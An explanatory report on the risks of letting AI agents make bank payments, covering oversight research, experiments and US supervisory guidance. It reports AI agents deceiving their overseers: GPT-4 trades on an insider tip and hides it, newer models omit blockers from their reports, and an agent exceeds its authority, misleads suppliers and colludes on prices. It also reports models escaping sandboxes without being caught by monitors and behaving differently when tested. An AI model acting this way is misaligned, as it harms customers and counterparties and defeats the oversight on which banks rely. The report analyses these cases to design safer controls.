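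Anthropic reports that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. A bank might get more scrutiny from the treasurer by asking for one decision on the outline of the Friday run, with its total, its new suppliers and its largest payments, than by asking for 200 separate approvals. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users give it more freedom. The bank should check that it has as many approvals as payments, because a payment that nobody had to approve will not appear in the approval log.

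### Why people make poor backups

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem, citing studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who only watch a machine also lose the skills they would need to take over from it, and they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and those skills matter most. Operators may therefore need more training as automation improves. For the treasurer, this might mean processing some invoices by hand every week.

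*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that both beginners and experts check automated systems too little when they have other tasks to do, and that practice alone does not fix this. It also found that training and instructions do not prevent people from following bad automated advice.

An experiment with doctors shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The error rate was artificially high, so these figures do not carry over to hospitals or banks,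 but the doctors had every reason to take the task seriously.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted errors keep reviewers alert as well as test them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training later relied less on the alarms but were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers may learn to look for the kind of error they have seen before and overlook others. A bank should therefore vary the planted errors, from a wrong amount to an order that makes no commercial sense.

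Planting false payments can also distort the measurement. A treasurer who sees 20 planted payments a month may check more carefully than one who sees two false payments that weren't planted, so the test could overstate how well payments are normally reviewed. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Telling the treasurer that some payments are tests, and revealing each one straight after the decision, should reduce this problem. Hsu and colleagues also want labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. These also matter for accuracy, since reviewers who fear for their jobs may reject good payments to be safe.

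Replacing the treasurer with several AI reviewers would not easily solve the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes because the judges' errors overlapped, much as the forecasting agents' errors did.

This research explains why Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an inattentive human. In the earlier example, a fault sends $50,000 to the wrong account every 30 seconds. At T3, the agent asks the treasurer about one doubtful payment and keeps sending the others. If the treasurer replies after four minutes and needs another 15 to understand the problem, the agent can send 38 more payments, worth $1.9 million. A T4 system that stops everything as soon as one payment fails a check would lose a payment or two.

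But the automatic stop makes the difference here, not the treasurer's absence. A bank could build the same stop into a T3 system and have the agent wait in its safe state until the treasurer had dealt with the problem. The stop also works only for faults that software can recognise. If a forged invoice matches every record, the T4 system will pay it, whereas an attentive treasurer might remember that the supplier closed last month. The argument therefore gives a strong reason not to rely on people to react quickly, but a much weaker reason to remove them. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was essential for failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

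### Safety cases and the lack of field results

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the supplier agent, the argument might be that the manufacturer can lose at most $400,000 in a day, that a loss of that size is very unlikely, that staff would discover it by the next morning, and that the bank has agreed to cover it. Each of these claims needs evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them.

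The Profile covers less than a safety case. It would support the first step well and the second to some extent, but the bank would need other evidence that staff would notice the loss and that it could afford to pay. However, the Profile's fixed format makes it much easier to compare agents and harder to leave out an inconvenient subject. A safety case can be long, persuasive and wrong, and it takes an expert to tell. The two work best together, with the Profile used as evidence in the safety case. Neither format guarantees a good result because, as Srivastava says of R-BED, a record can follow all the rules without the system being safe.

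The Profile's largest weakness is that nobody has shown it works. The draft contains no completed Profile of a real agent, no figures for what one costs, and no evidence that agents with good Profiles cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this. They plan to start by checking whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words, and they would reconsider the project if Level 1 Profiles proved expensive or of no use in decisions. They have not yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, and Level 3 cannot exist without one.

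Some of the other limitations that Hsu and colleagues state would remain even if the trials went well. A Profile describes the agent on the day of the test, and the agent may have changed since. Banks and vendors have an incentive to claim a favourable tier, although treating every claim without evidence as unprofiled should help. Banks with old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach, and without that list they cannot support the claim about its actions. Hsu and colleagues say such agents deserve close scrutiny whatever their tier, but a bank should go further and keep them away from payments. Fairness is outside the Profile's scope, so an agent could turn down far too many applicants with thin credit files and still meet every floor.

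Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which of the Profile's measures best predict real incidents. Researchers could start studying this without waiting for every bank to adopt the scheme. They could collect the settings and test records of some agents that later caused incidents and some that did not, then have assessors draw up Profiles without knowing which agents caused incidents. If those agents did not have clearly worse Profiles, banks would have little reason to pay for Level 3.

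## Experiments with agents that handle money

There is no field data yet on the Agent Reliability Profile, so the nearest evidence on how agents behave with money comes from experiments. Researchers have given agents simulated portfolios, a real shop and real trading accounts, and have tried to trick them into breaking financial rules. Because most of these agents had few of the controls a bank would add, the results are more useful for identifying what those controls must withstand than for predicting a bank's losses.

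### Apollo Research's simulated trader

In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a share trader at an invented firm (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*). The model read messages, looked up prices and placed trades in a simulated market without anyone approving them. A manager wrote that the firm needed better results, and the model searched for good trades but found none. Then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information.

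GPT-4 traded on the insider tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those, it left the tip out of its report to the manager and gave another reason for the purchase. Nobody had asked it to break a rule or lie. It traded on the tip less often when it was under less pressure or its instructions discouraged insider trading, but even an explicit ban did not stop it entirely.

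The experiment showed that a model can do this, but not how often one would in ordinary work, because the researchers had designed the story to create temptation. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A newer model may behave well on the same test because it recognises the story, which has been public for three years.

More recent tests cover the two halves of the experiment separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authority, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. The model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a big improvement, though the test did not involve finance. The strength of the 0% result depends on the number of cases, since even 100 cases without a violation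 would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Two of the latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. This finding comes from the section on "blocker deception" in OpenAI's November safety report on the two models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The manufacturer's supplier agent, for instance, might fail to find a delivery record and not mention it. The treasurer's Monday report should therefore come from the bank's payment records, with the agent's own account as a supplement.

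### Running a shop

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent called Claudius lost money selling goods to employees. They talked it into selling things below cost, especially tungsten cubes, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The most worrying failure for a bank, though less well known, is that Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. No fraudster was involved, and ordinary software that fills in the account number would have prevented the error.

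In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better procedures. It also added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the shop began to make money, according to The Decoder. Anthropic changed the models, tools and management at around the same time, so it is hard to say which of them helped.

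The AI chief executive probably deserves little of the credit. Anthropic found that it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The chief executive did not catch the problem, and a spending limit would not have caught it either. A bank that puts one AI agent in charge of another should test whether the supervisor will refuse requests.

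The shop's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent. They tested it more than honest customers would, but a criminal with thousands of dollars to gain would try harder.

Simulations allow many more runs than a real shop does. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a model operates a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, well ahead of one human player's $844. Its worst run ended with less than $500. In that run it misjudged a delivery, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime. All the models had runs that broke down, which the averages do not show.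 Five runs are also far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a hundred runs.

Researchers have since made these simulations longer and more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, an "Arena" in which several agents compete, and similar tests with supermarkets and online shops. It also points out that we can learn little from an agent's final balance about why it succeeded.

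Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had set a record on the year-long version. The model had also promised a customer a refund and kept the money, misled suppliers, and arranged with competitors in the Arena to fix prices. A ranking based only on the balance would have put it first. A supplier agent with a similar instruction to save money might treat the manufacturer's suppliers the same way.

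### Trading contests with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in autumn 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states the question as whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. All six received the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances at the end, on 3 November:

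| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The language models in the contest together lost about $17,700, or 30% of the money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more readily than the others. These three also finished last. In *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, the contest's founder told Benzinga that language models do not handle series of numbers very well, "but that's all the context we gave them". Benzinga credits Qwen's win to discipline and infrequent trading.

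The contest was much too short to support that explanation. A good trader who gains 20% in an average year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would still lose money in about 41% of 17-day periods, because the expected gain over 17 days is only about 0.9% and the standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points. It would take about four years of results to distinguish this trader's skill from luck with 95% confidence. If six traders had no skill and each had an even chance of a profit, at least two of them would make a profit 89% of the time.

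The large losses are more informative because they show how much risk the agents took. For the trader in this example, a 42% loss in 17 days would be ten typical swings, which is practically impossible. Four of the six models lost at least that much. An automatic limit that closed each account as soon as it had lost 10% would have saved about $16,400 of the $20,400 that these four lost. It might also have stopped the two winners, if they were ever down 10%.

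Even a long record of profits would omit most of what a bank needs to know about safety. A trader can follow every rule and still lose money, or break the rules to make a profit, as GPT-4 tried to do with its insider trade. A more useful contest would publish how often each agent tried to exceed its limits, how large its positions became, and whether its explanations matched its trades. Nof1 planned more statistical rigour for later rounds, and the next one began that November with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Larger accounts make mistakes more expensive without strengthening the evidence, which would require longer contests or repeated runs of each model.

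The most effective safeguard in the first contest was probably the small size of the accounts, because Nof1 had put up only $60,000 and was presumably prepared to lose it.

### How often attackers succeed

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) systematically measured how agents respond to people who want them to break the rules, which none of the experiments above did. It used 31 simulated workplaces in lending, insurance, securities, payments, compliance and risk management. Each had a working database and three to five weaknesses modelled on real regulatory cases, such as a way to get a fraudulent application approved. The researchers made eight attempts to exploit each of the 107 weaknesses, 856 in all, and added 107 legitimate requests. They judged an attack by what changed in the simulated firm's systems rather than by what the agent wrote.

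They tested ten models, and the results varied enormously. These are six of them:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Payment attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26% |

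Newer models may well do better, but the choice of model clearly matters, and so does the choice of measure. Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than Sonnet, yet attackers got through at least once on more of Haiku's weaknesses. The last column is more relevant for a bank because a fraudster can try again after a failure.

That column also shows that Sonnet's failures were concentrated in certain places. If they had been scattered at random, eight attempts at 7.4% each would have exploited about 46% of the weaknesses, but the actual figure was 21%. A bank that finds those places in its own system can put a hard block there or remove the permission, without having to make the model better at everything.

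Yang and colleagues also tested three "guard" models, which screen requests for signs of an attack. They found a severe trade-off between catching attacks and letting legitimate business through, and concluded that none of the defences was robust. Results were more encouraging in *AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier and more general benchmark whose tasks include online banking. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on the best agents succeeded in just under 25% of cases, and that adding a detector cut this to 8%.

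Such figures often do not hold up once attackers know about the defence. Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. A bank should therefore ask whether the testers tried to get past the specific defence, and discount the result heavily if they did not.

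The small number of test cases is another limit. *FinHarness* (2026) proposes a defence for financial agents and tests it mainly on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault. Every comparison sensibly uses the same agent, gpt-4o-mini, and changes only the defence. But even a defence that wrongly blocked none of the 107 legitimate requests could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%, at 95% confidence. For the manufacturer, that would mean up to 55 good invoices blocked a month. Likewise, a defence that stopped all 107 attacks could still miss up to 2.8% of fraud attempts, even if fraudsters used only the kinds of attack in the test.

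### Long tasks and reliable payments

AI agents can now complete some very long tasks, which might suggest that they can easily pay an invoice. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone.

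The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A payment system needs far more than a 50% chance of success. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR introduced the measure, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the one for 50%. If that still holds, *k* is about 0.86, and a 27-hour horizon implies the following:

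| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 32 seconds |
| 99.99% | 2 seconds |

The lower rows are illustrative because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On this curve, an invoice that takes a clerk five minutes would go wrong about 0.7% of the time, or 14 times a month for the manufacturer. By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer could remove the reviewer for payments up to $5,000 only if errors occurred less than once every two and a half months.

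Uncertainty about the 27 hours makes little difference to this. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far less than the factor of about 3,000 between the 50% and 99.9% rows.

The calculation could be too pessimistic for a narrow job. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might similarly handle every ordinary domestic invoice and fail on every credit note, and the bank could then let it pay those invoices and send the credit notes to a clerk. A failed task also does not always mean a wrong payment, because an agent that stops and asks for help fails METR's test but does what a bank would want.

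In other ways, the curve overstates what agents can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Its ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of that work may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, but the difference from 5.4 hours is large.

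Judgement is another weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Deciding whether a supplier's story makes sense is closer to designing such tests than to fixing a program, because the answer may take weeks to emerge.

The gap may not last, though. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If the 99.99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would rise from two seconds to five minutes in about two years. That would be enough for routine invoices by this measure, which does not account for attempted fraud.

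### When the agent recognises the test

All these measurements are reliable only if an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use, and that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects the scores to become more misleading as a result, and argues that a model with the same score as its predecessor may be worse. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model can recognise a test without acting differently. But a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the model changed its behaviour because of the test.

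An agent's ability to recognise tests can weaken a bank's evidence about it. As before, 10,000 test invoices handled without error would put an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the supplier agent's true error rate. If the agent recognised 90% of the invoices as tests and behaved better than usual on those, only the other 1,000 would show how it normally acts, and the limit would rise to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognised them all, the results would provide no evidence about its normal conduct, even if the bank tested another million invoices of the same kind.

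Whether an agent suspects a test matters much more for some failures than for others. An agent that cannot understand a credit note will probably misread it either way, but an agent might cut corners or hide a mistake only when nobody seems to be checking. Suspecting a test may also make an agent look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is playing a game might lie to imaginary suppliers, as in Vending-Bench, but treat real ones honestly. A bank can't safely assume that it would, though critics can't rule it out.

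Monitoring an agent in use supplements testing it beforehand, but monitoring is becoming harder too. One common method is to have a second AI model review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

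In one AISI test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor reviewed only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. About 16% of all its runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The researchers also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored.

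A bank can reduce the problem by making its tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. It could mix a few false invoices into the real ones, much like the errors planted to test reviewers, and continue this after launch. It can also compare the agent's behaviour before and after launch, such as how often it asks for help. A sudden change would suggest that the earlier tests were unrepresentative. Tests of the bank's own software avoid the problem, because a payment limit works the same way whatever the agent believes about its situation.

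### Which results carry over to a bank

A result applies to a bank's deployment only to the extent that the experiment included the bank's kind of controls. On that basis, the evidence falls roughly into these groups:

| Experiment | Controls around the model | Use to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's trader | Instructions only | Shows a kind of misconduct to plan for, but gives no usable rate |
| Vending-Bench | Instructions and simple tools | Shows that a good average can hide very bad runs |
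| METR's time horizons | Tools for doing the task | Helps to choose tasks, but says little about losses |
| Alpha Arena | A fixed amount of money | Shows risk-taking without a loss limit |
| FinVault | Simulated permissions, rules and logs, with known weaknesses | Helps to compare models and find weak points |
| Project Vend, second phase | Procedures and an AI supervisor | Shows that an AI supervisor can be too lenient |
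| AISI's escape tests | A sandbox and a monitor, with the model's safeguards off | Shows that a monitor should not be the only barrier |

The first three experiments mainly test the model. A bank can use them to decide what to guard against, but it can't estimate its losses by multiplying their failure rates by the number of payments it makes, because losses also depend on which payments its software blocks. Suppose an attacker persuades the supplier agent to pay a new account 6% of the time. If the bank's software accepts only approved accounts, those payments fail and nothing is lost. If the attacker instead persuades the agent to pay a false invoice from an approved supplier, the software may let the payment through, and the 6% rate then matters a great deal.

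Controls would also have helped with only part of Apollo's scenario. Banks keep lists of companies whose shares their staff may not trade, and software could apply such a list to an agent. But a bank adds a company to the list when it knows that it has inside information about that company. If a tip reached only the agent, the company would not be listed for that reason, and the trade might pass every check. A ceiling would limit the trade's size, and a record of the messages the agent had read would help investigators find out why it made the trade.

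A bank can measure how well its controls work by running the same attacks on its agent twice in a test copy of its systems, first with the controls off and then with them on. If 60 of 1,000 false invoices deceive the agent with the controls off, and three of those still lead to a payment with the controls on, the controls have stopped 95% of the invoices that deceived the agent. The bank can then fix those three failures and calculate the most that each could have cost.

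## US bank supervision and the gap left for agents

A US bank that collected such test results would have no official standard to compare them with. For 15 years, regulators had one set of guidance for banks' models, but in April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that excludes agents. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, gave its examiners a framework that covers agents. It sets out what examiners should consider but places no new obligations on banks.

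### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, attributes part of the losses to banks' failure to challenge those models.

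Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to develop models soundly, have independent people validate them, and keep monitoring them in use. The OCC (2011) described three parts of validation, which can be applied to the manufacturer's invoice-fraud score. To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether the design makes sense, for example whether a recent change of bank details is a sign of fraud. Ongoing monitoring checks that the data still arrive complete and that staff use the score only for its intended purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the score with what happened. If only 600 of 1,000 invoices with a 93% score turn out to be fraudulent, rather than about 930, the model needs repair.

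### Why an agent fits it badly

A validator can vary each input to the fraud score and see how the score changes, but the supplier agent has no fixed list of inputs to vary. It reads whatever suppliers write, including emails from people trying to deceive it.

An agent also chooses its own tools. If it has five tools and uses one at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million possible sequences. Most make no sense, but the validator can't list in advance the ones the agent will choose. The order matters because an agent that pays before checking delivery may lose the money.

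Outcomes analysis is also harder, because one run may produce two emails, a ledger entry and a payment rather than a single estimate. If the agent skips the delivery check and the goods happen to arrive, the run would look successful to anyone who compared only the payment with the delivery, although the same behaviour would lose money the next time a supplier failed to deliver.

Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to review each model at least once a year, which is not often enough for an agent. A vendor that released a new model every two months would change the agent about six times between annual reviews, and the bank might not know what had changed.

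American Banker's article adds that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with its own owner and validator, whereas one agent's output may become another's input. It cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure would depend heavily on how the agents were connected, so a bank could not apply it to its own system.

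Much of SR 11-7 would still work for agents. Independent experts can attack an agent, and a bank can keep a list of its agents, name an owner for each and monitor what they do. The guidance fits poorly mainly in validation, where the bank has to test a claim about the agent's limits instead of the accuracy of an estimate. The Agent Reliability Profile is one attempt to write down such a claim.

### The April 2026 replacement

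The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

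The agencies narrowed the scope of their model risk management guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that a model now has to be complex and that the definition no longer includes methods that apply "mathematical" theories. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

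The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The OCC's bulletin states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners could still criticize a bank with a badly validated fraud score for unsafe or unsound practices, but they would have to explain the danger rather than just point to a departure from the guidance.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. As a result, it covers the manufacturer's fraud score, which cannot send money, but not its other two pieces of software, which can.

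The exclusion does not exempt agents from supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the agencies recommend that banks use their broader risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Stanley (2026) similarly argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical but does not remove banks' obligation to address the risks.

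The agencies had a good reason to wait, because detailed rules written in April could not have drawn on the break-in at Hugging Face three months later. But they excluded a very broad category, which covers both a T0 tool that summarises research and a T4 agent that pays suppliers. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warned about this kind of grouping in risk management and supervision generally. Its example is the early 2000s, when the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether ordinary corporate debt or complicated bundles of mortgage securities. A bank that gave all its excluded AI tools the same light review would make a similar mistake.

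The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it since, so its specific questions are unknown. They could use it to collect figures that industry surveys leave out, such as the number of payments that agents complete without approval, and to ask what banks retest when a vendor changes the model.

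### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence. The title is misleading because the term usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC's definition is broad enough that an ordinary fraud score could count as SI. It also includes the technologies' "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", although an examiner would struggle to assess promise.

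The framework is mostly about generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance still covers other models. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. The last column below applies each pillar to the supplier agent:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | For the supplier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent has permission to take | Pay approved suppliers' domestic invoices, but never change bank details |
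| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is wrong | Up to $400,000 a day in payments that may be hard to recover |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment ceilings, a narrow login and a separate check of the delivery record |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named owner, with reports drawn from the bank's own payment records |
| Resilience | How the bank would detect and contain a failure, recover, and keep working | A tested kill switch and staff who can pay urgent invoices by hand |
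| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Regular attempts to get past the ceilings, with results that auditors can inspect |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the components in more detail. Under the purpose component, a bank may record what the agent is not designed to do, who can start it, and when a person should review or suspend it. Under the cybersecurity component, the bank may treat the agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", meaning everything an intruder could exploit. The resilience component also covers outside agents that reach the bank through its customer channels, so it is relevant even to a bank with no agents of its own.

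The OCC's main principle is that control could increase with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Sorting systems by consequence is better than sorting them by technology, as the April guidance does, because it applies to both the manufacturer's simple payment program and the agent.

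The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may consider include reversibility, autonomy, financial and customer impact, data sensitivity, the breadth of the agent's permissions, and its connections to other systems. The supplier agent would rate as high risk on most of these factors, though its invoices are less sensitive than customers' medical or credit records.

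These are tiers of risk, so they do not correspond to the T0 to T4 scale. Under the OCC's principle, a T2 agent that drafts $5 million wires for one-click approval might well need stricter controls than a T4 agent that can send at most $5,000 a day.

### What the framework would miss in the supplier agent

The OCC's framework covers two kinds of human involvement. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

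The supplier agent at T4 fits neither description if the treasurer only reads a report on Monday. Even a treasurer who watched the agent all day might lack a practical ability to intervene, because a faulty agent that paid $50,000 every 30 seconds would reach its $400,000 ceiling in under four minutes. An examiner should therefore compare how quickly a person could act with how quickly the agent could spend.

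A larger gap appears when a bank offers the same agent to many customers. If 1,000 similar manufacturers each had a $400,000 ceiling, a fault in the shared model could send out $400 million in a day. The OCC mentions interdependencies between systems as a factor in classifying risk, and Morrison Foerster says internal reports may include concentrations. But the OCC states that it is not implying "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". A bank could therefore classify each manufacturer's agent as a moderate risk without calculating the total. A ceiling across all customers would limit the damage, but the bank would need to know its total exposure to set one.

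The OCC says explicitly that its framework does not create supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much AI risk they will accept), and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework does not ban any autonomy tier, although the OCC suggests that more consequential uses may warrant tighter restrictions on autonomy. It also offers no safe harbour, so a bank that addressed all sixteen components could still face criticism if its agent lost a customer's money.

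Treating AI as part of existing risk categories is sensible, because a wrong payment is an operational loss whether an agent or a clerk makes it, and a separate AI department might know little about payments. But one faulty model can cause operational, credit and compliance problems together. If three departments each record their own part as small, nobody may notice the common cause.

### Why banks follow guidance that does not bind them

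Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, even though it lacks the force of a rule. An examiner's opinion matters to a bank for years, because examiners give banks confidential ratings and a poor rating can delay a merger or lead to closer supervision. Once a bank knows which questions an examiner may ask, preparing answers is usually cheaper than arguing that it doesn't have to give them.

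Under the OCC's rule on guidance, the agency will not take enforcement action or issue a "matter requiring attention" (a formal criticism that the bank has to address) for "non-compliance" with guidance. But examiners may still refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. Suppose an examiner finds that nobody has tested the supplier agent's kill switch. The examiner could not cite the bank for departing from guidance, but could argue that running a payment agent without a tested kill switch is unsafe, and point to guidance for examples of better practice.

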